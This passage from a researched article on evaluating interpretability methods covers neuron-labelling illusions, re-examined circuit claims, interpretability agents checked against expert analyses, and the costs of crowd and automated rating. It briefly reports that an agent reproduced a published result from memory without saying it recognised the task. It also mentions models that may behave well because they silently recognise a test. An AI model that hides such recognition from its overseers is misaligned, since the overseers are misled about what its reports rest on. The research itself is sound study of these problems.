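Defenders of tools that read activity often say the tools are meant to suggest ideas that an investigator can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from only a description of the behaviour. These cases show that a successful suggestion needs a control, as a heatmap does, but four cases are too few to show that such tools never suggest anything new.

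The researchers acknowledge that their test covers only behaviour that an edited prompt can explain, and anyone with access to the model could try the edit. Developers most need tools that examine a model's internals for questions that editing the prompt can't answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. No one knows the correct answers to those questions, so developers have to judge the tools by how they perform on easier ones.

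## Human interpretations that were later re-examined

Researchers who test an agent on an ordinary model, where nobody has planted an answer, often grade its work against a published expert analysis. This is fair only if the experts were right. Several well-known interpretations have looked incomplete or doubtful when researchers re-examined them, and in one case one of those researchers had helped publish the original. Unlike hurried raters, these skilled people misread networks because of the examples they looked at and the theories they started with.

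### A neuron whose meaning changed with the texts

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues identified the sentences in each of several text datasets that most activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. Readers often found a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences from one dataset and a different pattern in those from another.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 if a sentence is a question, plus another 4 if the sentence mentions a year. In a collection of quiz questions, every sentence gets the first 4, so the sentences that mention years have the highest activations, and a reader concludes that the neuron detects years. In a collection of dated history notes, every sentence mentions a year, so the few questions have the highest activations, and the reader concludes that the neuron detects questions. Both conclusions correctly identify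 what sets the top sentences apart from the rest of their collection, but each leaves out one of the two features the neuron responds to.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences have activations that lie close together, so the sentences furthest along a given direction tend to resemble one another. The illusion also appeared with combinations of neurons. The team recommended testing hypotheses on more than one dataset.

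Describing a neuron from its top-activating examples introduces selection bias, because the reader draws a conclusion about all of the neuron's activity from a sample chosen for being extreme. Expertise offers little protection, because the reader doesn't see the sentences that would contradict the description. A random sample helps, but can still miss a rare role. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) describes a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes. If 1% of a neuron's activations come from a second role, someone who reads 20 random activating examples has only an 18% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99²⁰). If the second role produces only weak activations, someone who reads the top-activating examples will never see it.

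### The cat-and-car neuron

A neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It is the most famous example of a neuron that responds to apparently unrelated things. Many researchers took such neurons as evidence for superposition, the hypothesis that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. If the hypothesis is right, one can learn almost nothing about a neuron's purpose from what it responds to.

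Nick Cammarata rejects this reading of the evidence in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied InceptionV1 at OpenAI and helped make the case for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, the new explanation is that the neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts.

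The V-shape interpretation deserves as much suspicion as the earlier one, because someone who looks at any two objects for long enough will find a resemblance between them. But it can be tested. If it is correct, the neuron should respond to V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car, and respond less to cats and cars with the V painted out.

Cammarata's other correction concerns a circuit and rests on a better kind of evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found that a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in a later layer. They and their colleagues presented this circuit in *Zoom In* (2020) as an example of superposition. They thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

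Storage of this kind is possible in principle. Suppose a picture of a dog raises one of three dog neurons to 1, depending on the breed, and a picture of a car raises all three to 0.4. A later neuron that sums the three gets 1 for a dog and 1.2 for a car, so it can detect cars with a threshold of 1.1. The explanation therefore requires a later neuron that uses the combination. Cammarata now reports that no such neuron exists and that the connections reflect ordinary generalisation. This was the only such circuit the team had shown, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

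This is an example of confirmation bias. The theory of superposition suggested a role for the odd connections, and the researchers accepted it without finding the neuron that the role required. Much of the argument then relied on a single example. Cammarata also blames the interpretability tools of the time, which made the network's later layers look more incoherent than they were. Incoherent results may come from the network or from the tool, and superposition gave researchers a reason to attribute them to the network.

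Cammarata's retraining experiments test the theory more directly. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata changed the architecture but kept the model size and training data the same, 99% to 100% were, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain the difference. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones.

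These results are good evidence that the mess in one network came mainly from its architecture, but weaker evidence about networks in general. Whether a neuron is "easy to interpret" is also a judgement, and people who did not know which version of the network the neuron came from would be better placed to make it.

### How many neurons have one job

From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates in the essay that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so the positive and negative activations count separately.

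Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes neurons look simpler. A neuron that responds to one thing with positive activations and to another with negative ones has two roles but counts as two successes. If 90% of poles had one role and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would have one role in only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and even those neurons could have two roles each.

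The estimate also depends on how far down the range of activations the analyst looks. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. An analyst could count this as one job with offshoots or as several jobs. Cammarata favours the first and has a theory of how the offshoots arise, called recursive generalisation. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call them unrelated.

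Cammarata does not treat the 90% figure as precise, but kept it in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. In small samples limited to strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions of success, so most of the difference cannot be attributed to any one of these.

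Other researchers objected soon after the essay appeared. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal computation, and said the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall situation significantly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

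Hilton's figure and Cammarata's measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Somebody could have an accurate label for almost every neuron and still not know how the neurons together produce an answer. One obstacle is the number of neurons involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active for each token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per label, a person would need 79 hours to read the labels for one token in the largest model.

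The 2.9% comes from a technical paper by Tigges and colleagues, which followed Cammarata's essay in November 2026. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's error rose by only 2.9%. This model sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts, and to one shared group that is always on. The test left out the shared group. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept was about 18%, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. This correction weakens the claim that most activations matter little, but does not overturn it.

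Tigges and colleagues also had agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but this was a weak test because the comparison was with random text. When the model's predictions of strong activations replaced the real ones, they undid 73% of the reparable damage from removing the neuron. The model could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Those texts show that a description captures something the neuron responds to, but not necessarily everything. The researchers concede that some neurons have unrelated functions.

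*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides independent support by examining what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That figure does not rule out neurons that contribute unrelated concepts in different texts.

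None of this work removes the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous author testingthewaters writes that one reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, including ones unlike the training data. A label that an analyst has checked only on familiar text is least reliable in those situations.

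### An agent against six published circuits

Researchers also use expert interpretations to check automated ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compares the explanations of an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 with published analyses of six circuits. In the best-known task, which the paper covers in two models, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to predict "Mary". The other circuits compare numbers, complete acronyms, name the colours of objects, and keep track of what is in which box. The six circuits range in size from eight to 64 components.

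The agent received the circuit's components and 20 prompts. It could see which words each attention head attended to, convert a component's activity into predicted words, and swap activations between prompts. After each round of results, it wrote down several hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It used its tools about 14 times per component on average. Claude then grouped the components by function, as the human analysts had done.

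Another language model, GPT-5, read each of the agent's explanations and matched it to one of the published ones. This test is lenient because the judge had to pick one. For the circuit that compares numbers, the experts had described only two groups, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The agent did fairly well, though it usually fell short of a perfect match. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass, did about as well.

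The researchers then examined the mismatches and found that some came from errors in the answer key. Experts had labelled one attention head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token immediately before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. Given the sample size, the true rate could be between about 34% and 50%.

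The label has some basis, since a head that attended at random would pick the previous token far less often in all but very short texts. It may also describe the head well on the prompts the experts studied. But it is a mistake to name a component for something it does less than half of the time. The same doubt applies to several heads in the box-tracking circuit. According to the published analysis, they fetch the contents of the relevant box, but neither automated system found that they did so consistently.

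An agent scored on agreement with experts loses marks for a correct answer if the experts' explanation is wrong. Planted circuits like those used to test HYVE avoid this problem. Scoring by agreement also gives no credit for good method. For the task with Mary and John, the agent tried other verbs, and sentences about a company and a client instead of two people. The one-pass system could not test its explanation on new sentences, yet it received similar marks.

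### An answer recalled from memory

An agent can also agree with the experts because it has read their paper. When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for Mary and John, it listed groups of attention heads by layer and number and gave the function of each, without running an experiment. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the published result. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

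A researcher who had read only the agent's reports would have had little reason to suspect this, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, seldom used the published terms, and did not reproduce the published analysis perfectly.

To find out whether the agent relied on its memory or on its experiments, the researchers gradually spoiled the experimental results. They shuffled each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

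(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

At α = 0 the agent sees the true result, and at α = 1 it sees only the shuffled one. An agent that works from memory should do equally well at any level of noise. Both systems did much worse once α passed 0.7, so they were using the experiments. Their accuracy hardly changed below that level, which is harder to interpret.

Suppose a head's true result gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "the" a probability of 0, and shuffling changes these to 0.1 and 0.8. With α at 0.5, the right answer, "Mary", still leads "the" by 0.45 to 0.40, but with α at 0.8, "the" leads by 0.64 to 0.24. An agent with no memory of the paper might therefore withstand moderate noise, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much recall contributed.

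### Swapping the weights

The researchers also devised a test that needs no expert. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what it passes on (OV). The researchers exchanged each set separately on 40 prompts and defined the distance between two heads as

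dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ [√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂)]

where JSD measures how much the model's predictions for the next token change after the exchange, and is 0 if they stay the same.

A good grouping puts heads that are close by this measure into the same group. For each head, let a be its average distance from the other heads in its group, and b its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

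s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head at an average distance of 0.1 from its own group and 0.2 from the nearest other group scores 0.5. If the distances were reversed, it would score −0.5 and would seem to belong in the other group. The table gives the average scores for the five circuits tested this way.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's average | Agent's best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
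| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts beat the agent's average on all five circuits, though on two of them the margin was tiny compared with the variation between the agent's runs. The margin was largest for box tracking, the circuit with 64 heads, where even the agent's best run scored below zero. The experts' advantage seems to have been greatest where there were the most components to organise.

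The agent's best run beat the experts on three circuits. Picking the best run is a legitimate use of the test because it requires no answer key. But the researchers picked that run by the same score they report for it, so some of its lead is due to luck. This matters most for acronyms, where there are only eight heads to group and the agent's scores varied widely.

The experts' scores are also low, between 0.02 and 0.21 on a scale that runs up to 1. Their groups are better than random ones, but heads in different groups often had similar effects. The test also does not evaluate the wording of an explanation, so it cannot detect when two interchangeable heads both have the wrong label.

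For four of the circuits, the agent's more coherent groupings also tended to match the experts' groupings more closely. The exception was the Pythia-160M circuit. It contains the doubtful previous-token head, but one head among 14 is unlikely to fully explain the exception.

### Why a wrong interpretation can feel right

Experiments on people suggest why experts do not notice such errors. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use SHAP and another interpretability tool to look for common problems in a model. They also surveyed 197 data scientists. Data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, even though they were the intended users.

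People also overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, an effect called the illusion of explanatory depth. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, then to write step-by-step explanations of how they work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to do this. A label like "previous-token head" can create the same feeling of understanding. A step-by-step explanation of the dog-neuron circuit would have had to name the neurons that read the car back out, and there were none.

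An interpreter's account of how they reached a conclusion may also be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked, nearly all denied that position had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often work out a plausible reason for their behaviour instead of observing the real one. An expert who says that a pattern was obvious from the examples may be doing the same. A record of which examples the expert saw, and in what order, would be better evidence of how they reached the conclusion.

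Shoppers and zips are very different from neural networks, so these two findings give reason to suspect that interpretability researchers go wrong but don't measure how often. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about how people explain machines. In the study, 54 people explained what a vehicle did in 14 driving scenes, and another 382 people then rated the explanations.

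The researchers distinguished explanations by purpose ("the car stopped to let them cross"), by mechanism ("it stopped because it ran out of fuel") and by what would have changed the outcome ("if nobody had been crossing, it would have kept going"). People rated explanations by purpose significantly better than explanations by what would have changed the outcome. The more an explanation seemed to refer to a purpose, the better and more trustworthy people found it, and this predicted their ratings better than any other quality the researchers measured. People mentioned mental states as often for self-driving cars as for human drivers.

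The comparison slightly favours explanations by purpose, because the researchers obtained counterfactual explanations by asking people to change the scene so that the car would act differently. This left people little room to mention the car's purpose. The ratings also measure plausibility, not faithfulness, though an explanation by purpose may well be faithful too, because a self-driving car plans a route to a destination.

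Explaining a structure by its purpose is riskier when the structure is inside a neural network. For example, saying that InceptionV1 spread its car feature across dog neurons *in order to* recover it later makes an untidy set of connections look like a sensible plan. An interpreter can still use such an explanation as a hypothesis, because it implies something to look for, in this case neurons that recover the car feature.

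### What language models share, and what people caught

Language models have some of these biases because people built the biases into the procedure. An explainer that receives only top-activating examples has the same selection bias as a person who reads only those examples, and it can also miss a neuron's effect on the output. The neuron that adds "John" already had an automated description from the system that outscored a human expert in Choi and colleagues' contest, but Shone and Dunlap note that the description does not mention John.

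Instructions can also create pressure to give a mixed component one name. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* is instructed to develop "a final unified hypothesis" that covers most of the prompts. This gives it a reason to ignore a head's behaviour in the remaining cases, even though its own experiments first cast doubt on the previous-token label.

The auditing agents that fixated on an early idea showed something like confirmation bias. Memory can add to this bias more in a language model than in any single human analyst, because the model may have been trained on most of the published interpretations. If one of them is mistaken, the model can repeat the mistake, and the repetition will look like independent confirmation. Having the model analyze a newly trained network would reduce this risk but not remove it, because Claude could guess plausible mechanisms even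 for tasks whose published analysis it did not appear to recall.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested only people, so it is less clear whether language models also prefer explanations that refer to purpose. Such a preference would not be surprising, because the models learned to write from people who have it.

Human experts still caught several things that the automated systems missed. The agent never reported that its model had knowledge of one of the published circuits, and the researchers learned this only by asking. In the box-tracking circuit, the experts found groups that no run of the agent matched. Cammarata describes a tool that attributed several unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron. Closer inspection showed the neuron was often active just before the word "boat". The tool could not have found this connection from any number of examples, because it looked only at the preceding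 text.

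## Time, money and rater error

The experts who caught what automated systems missed did so by looking closely, which takes time. Published prices for explanations range from a fraction of a cent to hundreds of dollars, but some cover one attempt at a description, others cover dozens of scored attempts, and others cover only checking.

### The price of a description

The most direct comparison comes from Transluce's contest, in which an expert described 100 neurons in six hours, or 3.6 minutes each, including writing and scoring about three drafts. For all 458,752 neurons in the same model, Choi and colleagues paid $15,951 for a language model to write descriptions and $5,174 for the computing time to score them. The total was $21,125, or about $0.046 per neuron.

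Describing all 458,752 neurons at the expert's pace of 3.6 minutes each would take about 27,500 hours, or almost 14 years at 2,000 hours a year. The expert would have to charge 77 cents an hour to match the machine's price. The true gap is about twice as large, because the machine described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and the expert described only one of the two. The machine's price includes 25 attempts at each description, but not the researchers' time.

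EleutherAI published much lower prices in July 2024. With GPT-4o mini, describing a million features cost $160, scoring the descriptions by detection or fuzzing cost another $125, and scoring them by simulation cost $4,700. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same steps cost $3,400, $2,540 and $96,000. But these prices cover only one attempt at each description and one batch of five excerpts for scoring. EleutherAI's full detection test used 70 excerpts, or 14 batches. With GPT-4o mini, that would cost about $1,750 per million features, 11 times as much as writing the descriptions.

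Interpretability agents take longer and cost more than a model that describes a feature in one attempt, because they run experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) compares the two methods on 26 features with GPT-4o mini. Writing a description in one attempt took 7 seconds and cost $0.0002, while the agent, which tests descriptions on new prompts and revises them, took 176 seconds and cost $0.0061.

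They project a cost of $0.124 per feature with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. This is probably too low, since the same projection gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, a third of what they measured. GPT-5.4's listed prices were 67 times higher than GPT-4o mini's, so scaling up the measured cost gives about $0.41. The SPAR agent cost about as much or more. Parkhamchuk and Payne report $0.39 to $1.70 per feature with Claude Haiku 4.5, for runs of 60,000 to 350,000 tokens.

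Agents that explain image models cost a similar amount. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used MAIA, an agent that generates and edits images to test hypotheses. They paid $65 for descriptions of 100 neurons in one model and $116 for 100 in another, including second attempts at neurons for which the first had produced nothing.

The table gives the price of one description, with the expert's time valued at an assumed $50 an hour.

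| Source | Explainer | Price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | GPT-4o mini | $0.00016 | One attempt, no scoring |
| EleutherAI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.0034 | One attempt, no scoring |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Agent with GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | Four rounds of tests and revisions |
| Choi and colleagues | Trained GPT-4o mini | $0.023 | 25 attempts, all scored |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.39–$1.70 | A long investigation with scoring |
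| Oikarinen and colleagues | MAIA with GPT-4o | $0.65–$1.16 | Experiments on images, some repeated |
| Choi and colleagues | Human expert | $3.00 | About three drafts, all scored |

It is unclear how much an agent improves descriptions for its extra cost. For each feature, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked the description from a single attempt against up to four that the agent had refined. A refined description came first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. If five equally good descriptions were ranked at random, one of the four refined ones would come first 80% of the time. The gain may therefore come mostly from having more descriptions to choose from.

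Refinement fixed some obvious omissions. One feature's original description mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology but left out that the text was in informal French, which the agent noticed.

### Hours per circuit

People take much longer to understand a circuit than a single neuron. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits its method found, even for prompts of only tens of words. Modern models can reason over thousands of words. Earlier circuit analyses also typically needed several researchers, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*.

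Much of this time goes into grouping features that play the same role in an attribution graph, which shows how a model's features influence one another and the output on one prompt. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model form the groups from descriptions of the features. By automatic scores, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. On a task with an intermediate step, such as working out the state before naming its capital, the language model found a group for that step on 97 of 100 prompts.

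The researchers then used the method on 1,000 graphs of the model completing text from Wikipedia. Even at two hours per graph, this would have taken one person about a year.

### What it costs to rate a description

Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a few cents per task, are cheaper than experts. Earlier studies mostly asked them whether a description fitted the images that activated a neuron most, but those images often don't show when a description is too broad or too narrow.

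In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the final version of their 2025 study, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues therefore score a description on the whole range of images. Workers say whether each image contains the described concept. As in simulation, the score is the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activations. This equals the average of AᵢCᵢ over all the images, where Aᵢ is the activation on image i and Cᵢ is the answer, each after subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

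The researchers paid $0.06 for a task of 15 images, or $0.004 per answer. At that rate, collecting three workers' answers on all 50,000 test images would cost 50,000 × 3 × $0.004 = $600 for one description of one neuron.

### Why mistakes swamp rare concepts

Even after spending $600, a researcher could get a badly wrong score. About 23% of workers' answers were wrong when compared with the images' known labels. The 2025 version gave an error rate of 13%, based on a test of only five neurons with clear concepts such as lizards.

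Suppose that 50 of the 50,000 images show a lizard and that a worker mislabels 23% of images, whether or not they show a lizard. The worker correctly says yes to about 38 of the lizards (50 × 0.77) and wrongly says yes to about 11,500 other images (49,950 × 0.23), so only about one yes in 300 is right. With these answers, a perfect description of a neuron that is active only on lizards would have a correlation of about 0.04 instead of 1.

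If three workers make independent mistakes, taking their majority answer reduces the error rate to 13% but raises the correlation only to 0.07. Real mistakes are probably less evenly spread across images, since few people would see a lizard in a photograph of a truck. But when a concept is this rare, even a small error rate produces more false sightings than real ones.

### Choosing which images to show

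Researchers can save money by showing workers only a sample of the images, but a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing no lizards. Importance sampling picks informative images more often and gives each of them less weight to compensate. It works best when the probability of picking each image is proportional to |AᵢCᵢ|, the size of its contribution to the correlation.

Nobody knows Cᵢ before asking the workers, so the researchers estimate it with SigLIP, a model that judges how well an image matches a piece of text. They draw 80% of the sample using SigLIP's estimates and 20% at random:

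q(i) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(i) + 0.2 / N

Each answer has a weight of (1/N) / q(i), where N is the number of images in the full set. The weight is the image's chance of selection in a purely random sample divided by its actual chance, q(i).

In a simplified example, suppose SigLIP picks out 100 images, including all 50 lizards, and treats them equally. Each is about 400 times as likely to be shown as in a random sample, so each answer about it counts as 1/400. About 144 of the 180 images shown will come from this group, and 72 of them will be lizards. The estimated share of lizards is 72 / 400 / 180 = 0.001, which is correct.

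If SigLIP misses a lizard, the random part of the sample can still include it. The random part also caps the weight of any answer at 5. Poor estimates from SigLIP make the result noisier but do not bias it. The method reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about one-thirteenth as many images.

### Combining the workers' answers

A majority vote treats two yeses out of three the same as three out of three. The researchers instead use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present, given the answers R:

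P(present | R) = P(R | present) P(present) / [P(R | present) P(present) + P(R | absent) P(absent)]

Suppose 5% of images contain the concept and workers are wrong 23% of the time. The probability that three workers all say yes is 0.77³ = 0.457 if the concept is present and 0.23³ = 0.012 if it is absent. By Bayes' rule, an image with three yeses has a 66% probability of containing the concept. With two yeses and one no, the probability is only 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as definitely present.

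The starting probability can also come from SigLIP's estimate for the image, so the result mixes human and machine judgement. This version did best, and pooling by Bayes' rule cut the number of answers needed per image to about a third.

Together, the two methods made the study about 40 times cheaper. The researchers rated 1,000 descriptions for $2,160, using 180 images and three workers for each. They estimate that random sampling with majority votes would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy. In the 2025 version, they had claimed that sampling cut the cost by a factor of 30 and pooling by a factor of five, together reducing it from $108,000 to $720. For the final version, they tested workers on ten neurons instead of five and revised all of these figures.

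Leaving out the workers is the cheapest option. SigLIP alone had only about 15% more error than the human study, although *Beyond Top Activations* still treats human evaluation as the gold standard.

### The descriptions that did best

The study compared five methods on 100 neurons in each of two image models. Linear Explanations did best overall. It normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but here it could use only one concept. It was also the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations. MAIA and another method based on language models did no better than simpler methods that match neurons to concepts. Their descriptions varied more in quality from neuron to neuron, and were often too specific because the methods focused on the images that activated each neuron most.

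The comparison may favour Linear Explanations, because it learned its descriptions from SigLIP's estimates and the main results used SigLIP to help interpret the workers' answers. In the 2025 version, Oikarinen and colleagues also reported results that interpreted the answers without SigLIP. Linear Explanations still came first on both models, with average correlations of 0.178 and 0.151, but its lead over the next method shrank to between 0.02 and 0.03. No method did well in absolute terms, as the best average correlation in the final version was only about 0.2.

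The researchers also warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over complex ones that require specialist knowledge. Pooling answers cannot correct this bias, because pooling assumes that mistakes are random. If most workers do not know what an ibex looks like, asking more of them will not correct the ratings of a description that mentions one. Specialist descriptions may need expert raters, who cost much more than $0.004 per answer. The two language-model methods used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, so newer models might do better.

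### The cost of checking

Automation has made descriptions so cheap to write that checking them can cost far more. At $2.16 per description, having crowd workers rate one description of every neuron in Transluce's model would cost about $991,000, or 47 times what Transluce spent on writing and scoring. The comparison is rough because the $2.16 figure comes from workers who rated images, and text takes longer to read.

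Automatic checks can be much cheaper. Transluce used the same excerpts to choose each description and to report its score. Scoring all the chosen descriptions on new excerpts would have taken another 116 hours of processor time, or about $210 at the rate Transluce paid. But automatic scores have the weaknesses the audits found. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* also observes that researchers often use automatic labels without checking them by intervening on the model.

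One way to save human time is to have a machine choose what people read. Patel and colleagues had a language model flag the interesting graphs among their 1,000 for human review. People then have fewer graphs to read, but they will not see a mistake in a graph that the model does not flag.

A thorough check can take as much work as writing the description by hand. For their audit of Delphi, Parkhamchuk and Payne obtained a human-written description of every feature for comparison, and had to examine all 50 to find the 19 faulty ones.

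## Choosing between people and automation for a given purpose

Nobody can check every explanation thoroughly, so anyone who uses these tools has to decide which ones need a person's attention, based on what each explanation is for. A researcher may lose a few minutes to a wrong label on one neuron among 400,000, but a loan applicant who is given the wrong reason for a refusal can spend months correcting the wrong thing.

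### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations by who takes part and what they do. Its main rule is that the test should match the claim.

| Level | What happens | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users do their real job, such as diagnosing patients | The explanation helps these users do this job |
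| Human-grounded | People, often not experts, do a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output | People can use this kind of explanation for this kind of task |
| Functionally-grounded | A formula scores the explanation and nobody takes part | The explanation has a property that other evidence must link to usefulness |

For tests of the first kind, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a comparison with human-written explanations. The experiments on heatmaps and SHAP scores mostly compared them with a placebo or with no explanation, so they can't show whether a colleague's explanation would have helped more.

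Tests without people are the cheapest. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the measure. They also accept such tests when a method is too new to try on people or when experiments on people would be unethical. Experiments with people have not yet validated most automatic scores for descriptions.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, found that researchers rarely tested explanations in real applications, because such tests take a long time and each applies to only one use. The survey also uses "functionally-grounded" for tests of how well an explanation reflects the model. These tests differ from formulas that measure simplicity, since a list of three rules is simple even if the model follows none of them.

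The levels therefore rank evidence about usefulness, not faithfulness. An unfaithful explanation can still help real users make better decisions, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation. A claim about how a model works needs evidence from an intervention or a planted answer, even if many people found the explanation helpful.

Some systems need no explanation, because either their mistakes have no serious consequences or people have studied them well enough to trust them. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples include postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Explanations become important when developers can't write down everything they want from a system, such as every situation in which a car must behave safely.

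### When a model may replace human raters

A researcher who wants a language model to rate descriptions in place of people usually reports how often the two agree. A figure of 80% doesn't settle the matter, because people also disagree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask instead whether the model agrees with a group of raters about as well as one of the group's own members does. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

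1. Leave out one rater. For each item, find the share of the other raters who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person left out.
2. Let ρ_model be the proportion of items on which the model does at least as well as this person, and ρ_person the proportion on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Use a t-test to check whether ρ_model > ρ_person − ε. The number ε is an allowance for the higher cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
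4. Repeat this for each rater, and correct the results for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose three experts and a model each judge whether 100 descriptions are accurate. When the researcher leaves out the first expert, the model and that expert tie on 80 descriptions, the model does better on 8 and the expert does better on 12. Ties count for both, so ρ_model is 0.88 and ρ_person is 0.92. The model did slightly worse, but it only has to beat 0.92 − 0.2 = 0.72. Its lead over that threshold is statistically significant, so it wins against this expert. If the raters were crowd workers, the model would have to beat 0.92 − 0.1 = 0.82, and its lead of 0.06 would be too small to rule out chance.

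The allowance, ε, sets how much accuracy to give up to save money, and it is largest where people's time costs most. This may suit a rough survey of a model's features, but it suits safety checks poorly because their raters are usually experts, whose higher cost makes the test more lenient. For high-stakes fields, Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the model to beat more than half of the raters. A smaller ε would also make the test stricter.

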